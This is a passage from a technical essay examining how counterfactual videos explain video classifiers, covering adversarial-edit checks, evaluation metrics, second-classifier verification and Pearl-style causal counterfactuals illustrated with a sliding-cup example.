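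Filling the mask's gaps with pixels from the unguided video would help separate these explanations. No restored pixel would then change by more than the threshold, so any remaining loss of accuracy would come mainly from removing faint guidance. LD-ViCE already generates the unguided video, so the test would need almost no extra computation. It would show how much accuracy depends on faint edits, but not whether those edits are meaningful.

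The face results are more reassuring. The flip rate fell from 1.00 to 0.96 at a threshold of 0.05 and to 0.79 at 0.10. Hwang and colleagues used a common limit for attacks on video, 4/255 per colour, or 0.047 summed over three colours. The 0.05 threshold would remove any pattern of that size, so most of the face counterfactuals evidently didn't need one. At 0.10, the mask can remove changes of about eight brightness levels per colour, which is enough to include a slight reddening of the skin.

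Two things weaken this argument. If the program stored pixel values from −1 to 1, each threshold would correspond to half as much brightness, and the comparison would hold only for the 79% that survived at 0.10. Also, the mask keeps the whole change wherever that change is large, so it would not remove a faint pattern on top of a moving mouth.

### Breaks and overflows that never happen

The clearest mismatch between label and picture is in LD-ViCE's attempts to make an object break or a container overflow. Only one of the four examples shows the intended event, yet VideoMAE often gave such videos the target label with high confidence. Varshney and colleagues selected the examples and report no flip rate for these actions, so they don't show how common the problem is.

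A weak generator could explain why no liquid spills. A real overflow needs a stream running down the outside of the container and a puddle that grows from frame to frame, and CogVideoX may be unable to create these from a partly noised clip. But a weak generator can't by itself explain why the classifier labeled the result as overflowing. The label must have changed because of either a feature the classifier had learned to associate with overflowing or a meaningless pattern in the video.

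If most containers filled to the brim in the training data go on to overflow, a classifier could learn the shortcut that a high liquid level means "overflows". The edits would then accurately explain a flawed classifier, like the "kicking" clips. The difference maps fit this reading fairly well, since the changes are mostly near the liquid's surface or the fold in the object. They seem to fit less well with Varshney and colleagues' suggestion that the classifier may rely on the background.

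The location of the changes doesn't establish whether they are adversarial, though, because an adversarial pattern could also concentrate around the hands and the object, where the classifier's output is likely to be most sensitive. In LD-ViCE's main version, the text prompt names the target class, so the generator may have raised the liquid because of the words "until it overflows", while a faint pattern changed the label.

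Running the classifier on real footage of a glass being filled to the brim without spilling could help distinguish a shortcut from an adversarial pattern. If the label is "overflows", the shortcut exists regardless of what the generator did. If the label is "pouring something into something", the rising liquid in the counterfactual was probably not enough to change the label, and an adversarial pattern becomes more likely. Repeating the search with a generator that can produce a convincing overflow would test a separate question, whether the search selects a real overflow when one is available.

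### What the scores miss

None of this shows up in the flip rate, because the target classifier is used both to guide the edit and to evaluate it. That is appropriate for measuring validity, which concerns only this classifier's output. But a flip rate of 1.00 after many gradient steps mainly shows that the search succeeded, and PGD succeeds just as well.

Varshney and colleagues also report temporal consistency. They turn each frame $x_t$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x_t)$ with CLIP's image encoder and average the cosine similarity of neighbouring frames:

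$$TC = \frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{t=1}^{F-1} \cos\bigl(\phi(x_t),\,\phi(x_{t+1})\bigr)$$

A frozen clip has the highest possible score of 1. A reversed clip has the same score as the original, because it contains the same pairs of neighbouring frames and cosine similarity doesn't depend on their order. The measure detects flicker and sudden jumps, but not whether the movement goes the right way or happens at all.

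This is a particular problem for the ultrasounds. When a counterfactual lowers the ejection fraction, the heart walls move less and neighbouring frames become more alike, which alone can raise the score. All the LD-ViCE versions score between 0.93 and 0.96, so they are hard to tell apart by this measure. Comparing each score with that of the original clip would make it easier to interpret, and comparing optical flow would also detect a reversal.

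Measures of closeness have the opposite weakness, because they can rate a barely visible edit as closer to the original than an obvious one. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 512 by 512 frame by 1/255 gives a summed squared difference of about 12. Changing every value in a 20 by 20 pixel patch at the corner of the mouth by 0.3 gives 108, so the invisible edit counts as nine times closer.

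Bender, Kunz and colleagues stopped reporting closeness and realism scores for this reason in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026). They argue that an edit spread thinly over the whole image scores well but gives the user no information, while a readable counterfactual clearly changes one factor. They also point out that FID describes a set of images, so it can't be used to evaluate a single explanation. Their work is on still images, but both objections apply equally to video.

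### A second classifier

Instead, Bender and colleagues count a flip only if a second classifier agrees. They train this classifier separately to imitate the target classifier $f$. With $f_2$ as the second classifier, $y'_i$ as the target class and $N$ as the number of original images, the non-adversarial flip rate is

$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)=y'_i\bigr]\;\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_2(x'_i)=y'_i\bigr]$$

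where each indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pattern that exploits the exact weights of $f$ will often fail on $f_2$, because the second network has different weights.

Bender and colleagues tested several methods on a classifier that detects blond hair. In its training images, hair colour matched the person's sex 98% of the time, so the classifier learned to use both. DiME, FastDiME and SCE generate counterfactuals by following the classifier's gradients. DiDAE, the method they introduce, changes one component of an image's features and uses a diffusion model to generate the resulting image.

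| | Flips confirmed by the second classifier, as a share of all images | Confirmed share of flips | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5% | 19.9% | 16.0 |
| FastDiME | 8.4% | 28.5% | 13.1 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 82.7% | 35.5 |

The first two columns imply that DiME changed the target classifier's label for nearly every image. It would look about as successful as SCE by the ordinary flip rate, but four out of five of its flips did not also change the second classifier's label.

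Classifiers can agree on an edit that isn't meaningful. Some adversarial patterns fool many networks trained on the same data, and Bender and colleagues found that SCE often painted masks and textures that no longer looked like parts of a face. The check can also reject a good explanation. If the target classifier has an unusual shortcut that the second one didn't learn, an edit that exposes it won't transfer. Training the second classifier on the first one's outputs makes this less likely, since the second can learn the shortcut too.

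For video, the second classifier should probably differ from the target in design as well as weights, for example by using convolution if the target uses attention. The "kicking" clips would be a good first test, because a second network trained to imitate the action classifier should also label the backward step "kicking" if the shortcut is real. The check takes little extra work, since it requires no new counterfactuals and the same second classifier can test every clip.

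### Retraining on the counterfactuals

The last column of the table measures how much the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. A teacher, either a person or a reliable classifier, first decides what each counterfactual changed. If only an irrelevant feature changed, such as the person's sex, the researchers add the counterfactual to the training set with the original hair label. After retraining, they measure accuracy on real images in which hair colour and sex are balanced. The gain is the percentage of the classifier's previous error that retraining removes. For example, raising accuracy from 57% to 64% removes 7 of the 43 percentage points of error, a gain of about 16%.

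DiDAE's images were more useful for retraining, even though SCE has far more confirmed flips. In an earlier comparison, which shares an author with this work, Delzer and Bender also found that retraining on counterfactuals was the most consistently effective of the correction methods they tested.

Bender and colleagues describe the gain as immune to meaningless edits, because the classifier learns nothing from them. This seems somewhat too strong, since robust training uses adversarial examples with their original labels and can change what a classifier relies on. On a synthetic dataset of squares, DiME had a gain of 69.1 even though only 8.0% of the images had a confirmed flip. Bender and colleagues note that a few good counterfactuals can be enough on simple datasets, which may have happened here. Either way, a high gain doesn't show that most of the counterfactuals are meaningful.

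Computing time would also be a problem for video. Bender and colleagues used 1,000 counterfactuals for each repair. BTTF takes two hours per counterfactual, so it would need 83 days on one processor to generate that many, while LD-ViCE could generate 1,000 ultrasound counterfactuals in about two hours.

### Disturbing the edit

Another check is to alter the counterfactual slightly and run the target classifier again. Compressing the video, shrinking it and restoring its size, or shifting it by one pixel would preserve a visible change such as a lowered brow, but might destroy a fine pattern.

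A video's frames can also be reordered or repeated. Hwang and colleagues attacked clips by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, which reduced the accuracy of four networks from 100% to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling the attacked frames brought accuracy back above 50% for three of the four, so the pattern added to each frame evidently works best at its original position in the clip. When they repeated a single attacked frame for the whole clip, accuracy was 46% to 61%, compared with 62% to 69% when the repeated frame was unaltered.

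A gentler version serves as a defence. It rebuilds the clip from short runs of nearby frames and combines the classifier's predictions over ten such rebuilds. For I3D, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 94.1% on attacked clips and fell only to 97.7% on clean ones. For X3D, accuracy on attacked clips reached only 37.6%.

The same procedure could test counterfactual videos, with real clips of the target class as a comparison. If real "sad" clips keep their label after the rebuild while the counterfactuals go back to "angry", the counterfactuals probably depend on a pattern tied to exact frames. If both groups lose their label, the classifier depends on the original frame order, and the test provides little evidence about the counterfactuals. The test would therefore be a poor choice for Shape-Moving, where the order of the frames determines the class.

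Some attacks would pass this test. Hwang and colleagues made networks misclassify 72% to 92% of clips by adding the same pattern to every frame, and rearranging the frames would leave that pattern in place. Compression or resizing is therefore also needed, again with real clips for comparison, because either can remove faint details that matter along with the attack.

### People and unguided controls

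People have to judge whether an edit is meaningful, and they should be asked separately what changed and which label fits the new clip. Viewers of the "kicking" counterfactual would probably notice the backward step and reject the label, and those two answers together would show that the classifier relies on a shortcut. If viewers notice no change, the edit has failed as an explanation, even if a second classifier also gives the clip the new label.

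An unguided reconstruction is the best clip to show viewers alongside the counterfactual. The original is sharper than any generated clip, so viewers could tell it from the counterfactual without noticing any change in expression. LD-ViCE's unguided video has the same loss of detail as its guided one. BTTF has no equivalent, but it could produce one by running the full 15 denoising steps from the noise found by inversion, before the search for a new label begins. Classifying these reconstructions can also show whether compression alone changes the label.

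The choice of clips matters as much as the questions. Bender and colleagues published every method's attempts, including the failures, on sixteen randomly drawn faces, and they suggest that a blinded human study of unfiltered counterfactuals would close a gap in their evaluation. Counterfactual videos need the same study, and even a few dozen randomly chosen clips would be informative. At two hours per clip, BTTF could produce 50 counterfactuals in just over four days.

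## Explaining the model and explaining the world

A counterfactual video can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because people can take it as the answer to either of two questions. The first is what label the classifier would have given a different video. The second is what would have happened in the scene, and what the camera would have recorded, if something had been different.

Suppose that in a 16-frame clip, a hand pushes a cup in frame 5, and the cup slides across a table and falls off the edge in frame 9. Painting out the hand and running the classifier shows how it would label the clip without the hand, but working out what would have happened without the push requires knowing how cups move.

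### A causal model of a clip

A structural causal model expresses such knowledge as equations. Each variable in the model is a function of its direct causes and of background conditions, which come from outside the model and usually go unobserved. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use this definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A small model of the cup clip has three kinds of equation:

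$$s_t := m(s_{t-1}, a_t, u_t), \qquad x_t := r(s_t, e_t), \qquad y := f(x_1,\dots,x_{16})$$

The state $s_t$ describes the scene at frame $t$, including the cup's position and speed. It depends on the previous state, on the action $a_t$ (here, the push) and on unobserved influences $u_t$, such as the roughness of the table. The camera turns each state into a frame $x_t$, adding noise $e_t$, and the classifier $f$ turns the frames into a label $y$. The sign := means that the right side produces the left side and not the reverse.

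Answering the question about the classifier requires only the last equation, so the input can be any 16 frames, even ones that no camera could have recorded. Answering the question about the scene also requires the first two equations, which nobody knows exactly for real footage.

For the cup, let $p_t$ be its distance from its starting point in centimetres, and $v_t$ the distance it moves in frame $t$. The table slows it by the same unknown amount $u$ in every frame:

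$$v_t := \max(0,\; v_{t-1} + a_t - u), \qquad p_t := p_{t-1} + v_t$$

The edge is at 20 cm. The cup stands still for the first four frames. In frames 5 to 9 it is at 6, 11, 15, 18 and 20 cm. It then falls and lies on the floor for the last seven frames.

### Inferring, intervening and recomputing

Pearl's method for working out what would have happened has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the background conditions from what the clip shows. The cup's speed drops by 1 in each frame, so $u$ is 1. It moves 6 cm in frame 5, so the push was 7. The second step, action, is an intervention, which replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Here it sets $a_5$ to 0, regardless of what made the person push. The third step, prediction, runs the equations again with the inferred value of $u$, and this time the cup never moves.

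The first step matters more when the change is smaller. With a push of 4 instead of 7, the cup stops after 6 cm. On a frictionless table ($u = 0$), the same push would carry it over the edge in frame 9, so the answer for this cup depends on how rough the table is.

| Edit | Cup's position in frames 5 to 9 | Frames that change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 11, 15, 18, 20 | None | Falls in frame 9 |
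| No push, recomputed | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 to 16 | Stays where it was |
| Push of 4, recomputed | 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 to 16 | Stops 14 cm from the edge |
| Only frame 5 edited | 0, 11, 15, 18, 20 | 5 | Slides and falls without a push |

Changing only frame 5 is by far the smallest edit, but it leaves a cup that falls unpushed.

This problem is much less severe for photographs. If a photograph shows a hand touching a cup, the fall happens after the picture was taken, so an editor can remove the hand and change little else. A photograph does contain some effects, such as the hand's shadow, but a video classifier's input includes much of what an event causes. A coherent edit has to change the push, the slide and the fall together, which here means changing 12 of the 16 frames. The first four frames stay the same because an intervention affects only what comes after it in the causal order.

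### Changing what came before

To show what the clip would have looked like if the cup had not fallen, an intervention could set the cup's position in frame 9 to 18 cm and its speed to 0. The first eight frames stay the same, and the cup, which had been sliding at 3 cm per frame, stops abruptly. Philosophers who favour this reading of counterfactuals call such a break in the laws of nature a "small miracle".

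A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions. A push of 6.8 would have left the cup at 19.8 cm, just short of the edge, and a slightly rougher table, with $u$ at 1.05, would have left it at 19.95 cm. In both versions the cup moves a little more slowly from frame 5 onwards, so the edit changes frames before the moment in question.

There are many such answers, and choosing among them requires a measure of how close two sets of background conditions are. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define a probability for each alternative set $u^*$ given the actual set $u$. One option is

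$$P_B(u^* \mid u) \propto \exp\{-d(u^*, u)\}$$

so that closer conditions are more probable. The choice of $d$ matters here as much as it did for Wachter and colleagues' law students. In plain numbers, the rougher table is the smaller change (0.05 against 0.2). As a share of the original value, the weaker push is smaller (about 3% against 5%).

The two kinds of counterfactual can also give opposite answers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues work through an example of Pearl's in which a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have died if the first rifleman had not shot. With an intervention, the first rifle jams, say, and the second rifleman still kills the prisoner. With backtracking, the first rifleman does not shoot because the court gave no order, so the prisoner lives. The paper also reviews psychological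 experiments, which suggest that people backtrack more when asked what would have caused the imagined event, and less when asked about its effects. Two viewers of the same counterfactual video may therefore draw different conclusions from it, depending on what they want to know.

### Which kind an explanation resembles

Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that Wachter and colleagues' formula changes some input features and holds the rest at their original values, without tracing the effects of the change forwards or its causes backwards. They think this is a mistake when the explanation is meant as advice on what to do. For example, an applicant who raises her income will probably also have more savings, and a bank's model may use both. For understanding or contesting a decision, they suggest backtracking, where the explanation is the input most likely to have come with the other label.

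*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to compute backtracking counterfactuals with deep generative models, and states that it includes methods for counterfactual explanation as a special case. The two positions seem compatible. If every input has its own separate background condition, changing one input doesn't require changing any other, and the nearest input with another label is also a backtracking counterfactual. The positions differ when the inputs depend on each other, as the frames of a video do.

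BTTF looks more like backtracking than intervention. It targets a different label, keeps the generator and the classifier fixed, and changes the starting noise, which determines everything else. LD-ViCE is less clear, because at every step it overwrites the latent that the generator's equations would have produced. But both methods keep the generator's laws fixed. Those laws describe how noise becomes video, and they match the laws of sliding cups only as far as the generator has learned them.

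Backtracking also can't show which of two variables causes the other. If $X$ causes $Y$ in one model and $Y$ causes $X$ in another, but both variables always take the value of the same background condition, the two models have the same backtracking counterfactuals. So a generated clip in which both the hand and the cup stay still isn't evidence that the generator has learned that hands move cups.

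### What inversion recovers

BTTF's inversion stage, which searches for starting noise that reproduces the original clip, bears a fairly loose resemblance to Pearl's first step. Both infer something hidden from an observed video and then use it to compute a different one.

The most important difference is the meaning of the hidden quantity. Abduction on the cup clip yields the roughness of the table, whereas inversion yields a large array of noise values that jointly determine the push, the slide, the lighting and the grain of the picture. No part of that array stands for the table, so if the search changes the noise to remove the push, it may change the table too.

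In Pearl's method, the background conditions stay fixed after the first step, and any change in the outcome comes from the intervention. BTTF instead starts from the recovered noise, its equivalent of those conditions, and alters it until the label changes. The recovered noise is also probably only a rough match for the original.

Even a perfectly realistic generator, perfectly inverted, can give the wrong counterfactual. Suppose a generator draws noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution, and makes a cup slide $10 + z$ cm after a gentle push and $20 + z$ cm after a hard one. A second generator uses $10 + z$ and $20 - z$. Since $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, both generators produce the same distribution of videos for each kind of push, and we could not tell them apart from any amount of ordinary footage. Suppose a cup slides 11 cm after a gentle push. Inversion gives $z = 1$ in both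 generators. If the push had been hard, the cup would have slid 21 cm according to the first generator and 19 cm according to the second. As von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, interventional counterfactuals therefore require knowledge of the equations themselves, not just data that fit them.

Wang and colleagues aim to explain a classifier, so inversion only needs to keep the search near the original clip. They don't claim to recover the facts of the filmed scene.

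### A heart with another ejection fraction

Other methods do address the question about the scene. *D'ARTAGNAN* (Reynaud, Vlontzos et al., 2022) estimates what a patient's heart ultrasound would look like if the ejection fraction were different. In its causal graph, the output video depends on the ejection fraction, which is treated as the cause to be changed; the patient's original video, which supplies the anatomy and the look of the recording; and unobserved noise.

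They replace Pearl's three steps with a twin network, which computes the actual and the alternative outcome side by side. Both branches have the same weights and receive the same original video and the same noise. One receives the true ejection fraction and the other a different value. Three losses train the network:

- The branch with the true value has to reproduce the original video.
- A separate network, trained beforehand to estimate ejection fraction, has to read the requested value from the other branch's video.
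- A discriminator, trained to tell generated frames from real ones, has to accept the generated frames as real.

Reynaud and colleagues first tested the idea on handwritten digits that a program had made thinner, thicker or swollen. The program could produce every version of every digit, so the correct counterfactual was known. The model's images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.67 to the correct ones, for both the actual and the alternative versions. This comparison is impossible for hearts, because nobody can record the same heartbeat with a different ejection fraction.

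On 1,233 test videos, they generated 100 versions of each counterfactual with different noise and kept the one whose estimated ejection fraction was closest to the requested value. The average error was still 15.7 percentage points, with an $R^2$ of 0.51, and SSIM with the original was 0.79. The selection also departs from Pearl's first step, abduction. With the digits, they did a kind of abduction by trial and error, choosing the noise that best reproduced the known picture. They chose the noise for the hearts by how well it hit the target, which gives no information about the patient's unobserved condition.

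Reynaud and colleagues state two assumptions behind the causal reading: there are no unmeasured common causes, and every ejection fraction is possible for every value of the other inputs. The second assumption looks doubtful here, because the original video already shows how strongly the heart pumps. If it shows a heart pumping out 55% of its blood, an ejection fraction of 35% is close to impossible. The network therefore receives conflicting ejection fractions, one from the video and one from the number, which may help explain the large errors.

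*Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis* (2023), the diffusion method that Varshney and colleagues compared with LD-ViCE, addresses this by giving the model a single frame instead of the whole video. It reports an $R^2$ 38 points higher than D'ARTAGNAN's and attributes the better separation to the lack of motion in the input. A single frame also leaves out information about the patient, such as how regularly the heart beats. Experts correctly identified only 43% of its counterfactual videos as generated. This is good evidence that the videos are realistic, but a realistic heart with the requested ejection fraction may still differ from how this patient's heart would have looked.

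The request to show a heart as it would look "had the ejection fraction been 35%" is ambiguous. A ventricle that fills to 120 ml and empties to 54 ml has an ejection fraction of 55%. The fraction would be 35% if the ventricle emptied only to 78 ml, or if it filled only to 83 ml and still emptied to 54 ml. These two hearts would look different on the screen. Specifying a disease or a drug as the cause would determine which one to show, but neither is in the graph.

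### A causal graph in the prompt

*Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* introduces CSVC, which edits videos of faces. In its causal graph, age and gender each affect whether someone has a beard and whether they are bald. GPT-4, a language model, receives this graph with a description of the original video and writes a new description for each intervention. If the original is "He is young", changing his age gives "He is old, he has a beard, he is bald". Changing his beard gives "He is young, he has a beard", because a beard doesn't affect age.

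An existing video editor then edits the video to match the new description. A second model examines one frame of the result and criticises the prompt, and a language model rewrites the prompt, up to twice. When "A woman is young" failed to make an elderly woman look younger, the language model rewrote it as "A woman in her early 20s with vibrant expression". The edit worked, but the new prompt also specified a different expression, although expression is not in the graph and the instructions were to leave it unchanged.

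The paper maps its procedure onto Pearl's steps. Recovering the editor's noise from the original video is abduction, the new prompt is the action, and generating from both is the prediction. The noise has the same limits as BTTF's. The procedure also does no abduction for the variables in the graph. The equations should specify how a particular man's beard depends on his age and his own habits, and a young man without a beard may well shave. GPT-4's examples give him a beard in old age anyway, which turns "older men are more likely to have a beard" into a rule that applies to everyone.

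For beards and baldness, CSVC adds an instruction to leave age and gender out of the rewritten prompt, so that the editor can produce unusual combinations such as a woman with a beard. This imitates an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. The experiments applied four interventions to each of 67 videos, using three editors. A vision-language model then answered multiple-choice questions about a frame of each edited video. These are the percentages of correct answers for TokenFlow, one of the editors.

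| Changed attribute | First prompt | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten, without age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 67.2 | 90.9 | 94.0 |
| Gender | 83.6 | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| Beard | 38.8 | 42.6 | 76.1 |
| Baldness | 52.2 | 55.2 | 70.1 |

The answers counted as correct come from descriptions that GPT-4 wrote using the graph, so the experiment tests whether the edit follows the graph, not whether the graph is right. The gain for beards may also be misleading, because an editor can add a beard to a woman by turning her into a man. Neither a question about the beard nor the text-based measure of closeness, which deliberately leaves out all four attributes, would detect this.

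This causal model includes almost nothing about time. All four variables are static features, and the questions concern single frames. The graph contains nothing like a push that leads to a fall, so the method would need a different graph, and probably a different way of checking the results, to answer the question about the cup.

### Causally sound videos and classifiers

Neither D'ARTAGNAN nor CSVC is meant to explain a classifier. Wang and colleagues treat counterfactual generation, which creates alternative versions of data, as a separate field from counterfactual explanation. The outputs can look very similar. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single frame, has a language model propose several actions that could follow, and generates a clip of each with a video model from the same family as BTTF's. The clips share a scene and differ in the action, as BTTF's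 do. But the language model chose the actions without any influence from a classifier, and the purpose was to build about 26,000 training examples for models that answer questions about videos.

If a video made this way keeps its original label, it shows only that the change isn't enough to alter the classifier's label. Even if the label does change, a causally sound edit can leave the reason unclear. Suppose a classifier labels the cup clip "pushing something off a table", and the recomputed clip without the push gets another label. The hand, the slide and the fall have all disappeared, and the classifier could have relied on any of them. CSVC's aged man has the same problem, since he differs from the original in beard and hair as well as age.

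Varshney and colleagues describe LD-ViCE's guidance, which comes from the target model, as causal. The term is reasonable if it means that the edits cause the model's output to change, but the guidance contains no information about what causes a heart to pump less. D'ARTAGNAN falls between explaining a model and explaining a heart, because its generator learned from the gradients of the network that estimates ejection fraction. Its videos may partly reflect that network's biases, although Reynaud and colleagues present them as answers about patients.

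The impossible clips are often more useful for finding out what the classifier relied on. Painting out the hand in frame 5 tests whether the push matters when the slide and the fall are still there. Putting the cup back on the table from frame 9 onwards tests whether the fall matters. These edits separate events that always occur together in real footage, although the jumps they create could also affect the label, as freezing a frame can. The advantage of the recomputed clip is that its correct label is clear. If the classifier still outputs "pushing something off a table" when nobody touches the cup and it never moves, the classifier is wrong.

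## What causal claims a counterfactual video supports

Suppose a classifier labels a clip of someone saluting "salute". In the counterfactual video, the same person steps back and lowers an arm, and the label is "kicking". A viewer who compares the clips could draw any of six conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The classifier labels the second video differently.
2. The whole difference between the videos changed the label.
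3. A named part of the difference, the step back, changed the label.
4. The classifier relies on steps back in general.
5. It learned this from a flaw in its training data.
6. Stepping back causes kicks.

The two clips show that the label changed and that the differences between the clips, taken together, caused the change. They make it more plausible that the step back affected the label, that the classifier relies on such steps, and that it learned to do so from its training data, but each of these claims needs further tests. The clips provide no evidence that stepping back causes kicks.

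### The label and the whole difference

Checking the label takes one run of the classifier on the file viewers will watch. A generator outputs decimal numbers, and saving them as an ordinary video rounds and compresses them. If the classifier labels the saved file "salute" again, the file is not a counterfactual.

A classifier with fixed weights normally returns the same scores for the same frames. If it processes two clips in the same way and labels them differently, the difference between the clips must be the cause, because nothing else changed. This is a causal claim about the classifier, not the person in the video. Classifiers that choose frames at random need several runs on each clip.

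*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which generates counterfactuals for deepfake detectors, places counterfactual reasoning on the top rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The rungs are association (what if I see this?), intervention (what if I do this?) and counterfactuals (what if I had done this?). A question on the top rung has the form

$$P(Y_{X=x'} = y \mid E = e)$$

which is the probability that the outcome $Y$ would have been $y$ if $X$ had been $x'$, given the observed evidence $e$. This is usually hard to work out because it depends on hidden conditions, such as the roughness of the table under the sliding cup. A fixed classifier $f$ has no hidden conditions. The probability is 1 if $f(x') = y$ and 0 otherwise, whatever the evidence, so a single run of the classifier answers the question. But $X$ is the entire video, so the answer doesn't separate the step from the arm.

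### One part of the difference

Separating the effects of the step and the arm drop requires two more clips, each with only one of them. The "kicking" scores in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| | Arm stays up | Arm drops |
|---|---|---|
| Person stays in place | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Person steps back | 0.70 | 0.97 |

On its own, the step raises the score by 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, and the arm drop raises it by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Together they raise it by 0.95, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. The remainder is the interaction:

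$$0.97 - 0.70 - 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.24$$

The arm drop adds 0.03 to the score when the person stays in place but 0.27 when the person steps back, so no single number describes its effect. A score of 0.70 is enough to change the label, so the step alone changes it but the arm drop alone does not.

A counterfactual explanation gives only two scores, 0.02 and 0.97. They would be the same if the arm drop alone scored 0.95 and the step had almost no effect.

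Two changes that contribute independent evidence may seem to strengthen or weaken each other when their effects are measured in probabilities, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Using odds avoids this problem. Here the step multiplies the odds of "kicking" by about 114 and the arm drop multiplies them by 2.6, so together they would multiply the odds by about 295 if they worked independently. The actual factor is about 1,584, so the classifier does respond to the combination.

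Testing every combination of ten changes between the original video and the counterfactual would take 1,024 clips, because each additional change doubles the number. Adding each change alone to the original and removing each alone from the counterfactual takes only 20 new clips, but it can miss interactions among several changes.

### Changes linked in time

Some changes can't be separated without making an impossible video. If $p_1$ is a person's position in the first frame and $v_t$ is how far they move before frame $t$, their position in the last frame is

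$$p_F = p_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{F} v_t$$

BTTF fixes $p_1$, so a person can end up further back only by moving back. A classifier might respond to the movement or to the final position, and no continuous video with the same first frame can change the final position without the movement. Having the person step back and then return keeps the final position the same but adds a forward movement. Cutting directly to the new position removes the movement but adds a jump, which, like a frozen frame, can affect the label.

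Whether to separate the changes also depends on the question being asked. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) intervenes on a causal model of what is in the picture, lets the other factors change in response, generates several images, and averages the change in the classifier's output to get the total effect. In the invented example, if people always drop their arm when they step back, the total effect of stepping back is 0.95, compared with 0.68 when the arm stays up. The total effect is the right figure for predicting how the classifier will respond to people who step back, while 0.68 is its response to the step alone.

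### Naming the part

People can misdescribe an edit even when it changes only one thing. Bender and colleagues used DiDAE, which edits one component of an image's features at a time, to look for shortcuts in an image classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They count a flip as verified only if the real classifier changes its label and a new measurement shows that the component moved in the intended direction.

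A component automatically named "tracks" produced 40 verified flips. Images from before and after the edit showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, rather than rails anywhere in the picture. Two other components, named "bin" and "travelling", actually changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class.

The check shows that the intended component moved, but not that everything else stayed the same. An equivalent check for video would measure how far the person stepped back and how much the arms, background and camera moved.

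### The generator as a confounder

A video generator often makes several changes at once. Suppose the classifier's gradient pushes the video only towards a step back, but the generator was trained on footage in which people drop their arms as they step back. The counterfactual will show both movements, and a viewer may think the arm drop changed the label. The generator is then a confounder, because it produces both changes and makes one look responsible for the other's effect.

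*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that standard image generators, when instructed to alter a smile, eye colour or hair, often change the clothing or background as well. It proposes using adversarial images instead to make classifiers less biased. This avoids the generator's associations, but people can't readily see what an adversarial edit changed, so adversarial images are better suited to retraining than to explanation.

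*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) calculates causal scores for attributes from generated images, but states that it does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) identifies one source of the problem. Many diffusion models strengthen the effect of a request by exaggerating the difference between the noise they predict with and without it. If the request lists several attributes, this can also exaggerate those that should stay the same. The paper proposes grouping attributes by causal role, so that the attribute being changed can be guided separately from the rest.

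The generator also limits which edits are possible. If a classifier responds most strongly to a raised leg, but the generator rarely produces one from a particular first frame, the search may return a step back instead. The viewer would then learn which available movement worked best but never see the more important one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that BTTF's explanations are faithful to the classifier's decision mechanism, because the prompt is the same for every class and only the target classifier guides the search. But the generator can still link movements that usually occur together, or favour movements that were common in its training clips.

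This matters particularly for the action classifier, because Wang and colleagues adapted the generator on that classifier's training set. If people in those clips often step back when someone kicks, the generator has learned to produce that movement, and the classifier may have learned to associate it with kicking.

Running the search with a different generator and comparing the edits would help show whether an edit reflects the classifier. Varshney and colleagues tested LD-ViCE with and without adapting its generator to each dataset. On faces, the flip rate was 1.00 either way, although FVD was worse without adaptation (35.5 compared with 28.1). On heart ultrasounds, the average error was 0.28 percentage points without adaptation and 0.29 with it. The search can therefore reach its target without an adapted generator, but these averages don't show whether the two generators made the same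 edits to each clip.

In another example, from LD-ViCE's face videos, the guided video differs from the original around the mouth and eyes, but also around a microphone. Varshney and colleagues attribute the change around the microphone to leftover noise from the generator. They may well be right, but the dataset includes interviews and speeches, so a classifier could have learned to associate microphones with certain expressions. Changing only the microphone and running the classifier again would show whether it affects the label in that clip.

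### Other videos with the same label

In the invented example, removing the step back from the counterfactual lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.05. The step is therefore necessary for that video's "kicking" label, but a raised leg might produce the same label in another video without a step back.

Many different videos can serve as counterfactuals for the same original. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that, in principle, any image that changes the classification is a counterfactual explanation. Even choosing the closest counterfactual doesn't show that a change is necessary for the new label. The closest video might contain a step back, while a slightly more distant one gets the same label without it.

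Only one of BTTF's two "cheer" versions of the "salute" clip includes a step to the right, so the step isn't needed for that label. A viewer who had seen only the version with the step could not have known this. Raising both arms may be needed because it appears in both versions, but another run might produce a "cheer" without it.

Repeating the search for a counterfactual is useful if researchers compare the edits as well as the scores. Varshney and colleagues repeated all their experiments five times and got the same flip rates to two decimal places. An average over thousands of face clips can be that stable even if the individual edits differ between runs. Changes that appear in every run are better candidates for what the classifier needs, although they may also come from the generator's biases if every run uses the same generator.

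One counterexample can refute a general claim. If a clip clearly contains no kick and the classifier labels it "kicking", then the classifier doesn't require a kick for that label, no matter how many other features can also produce it.

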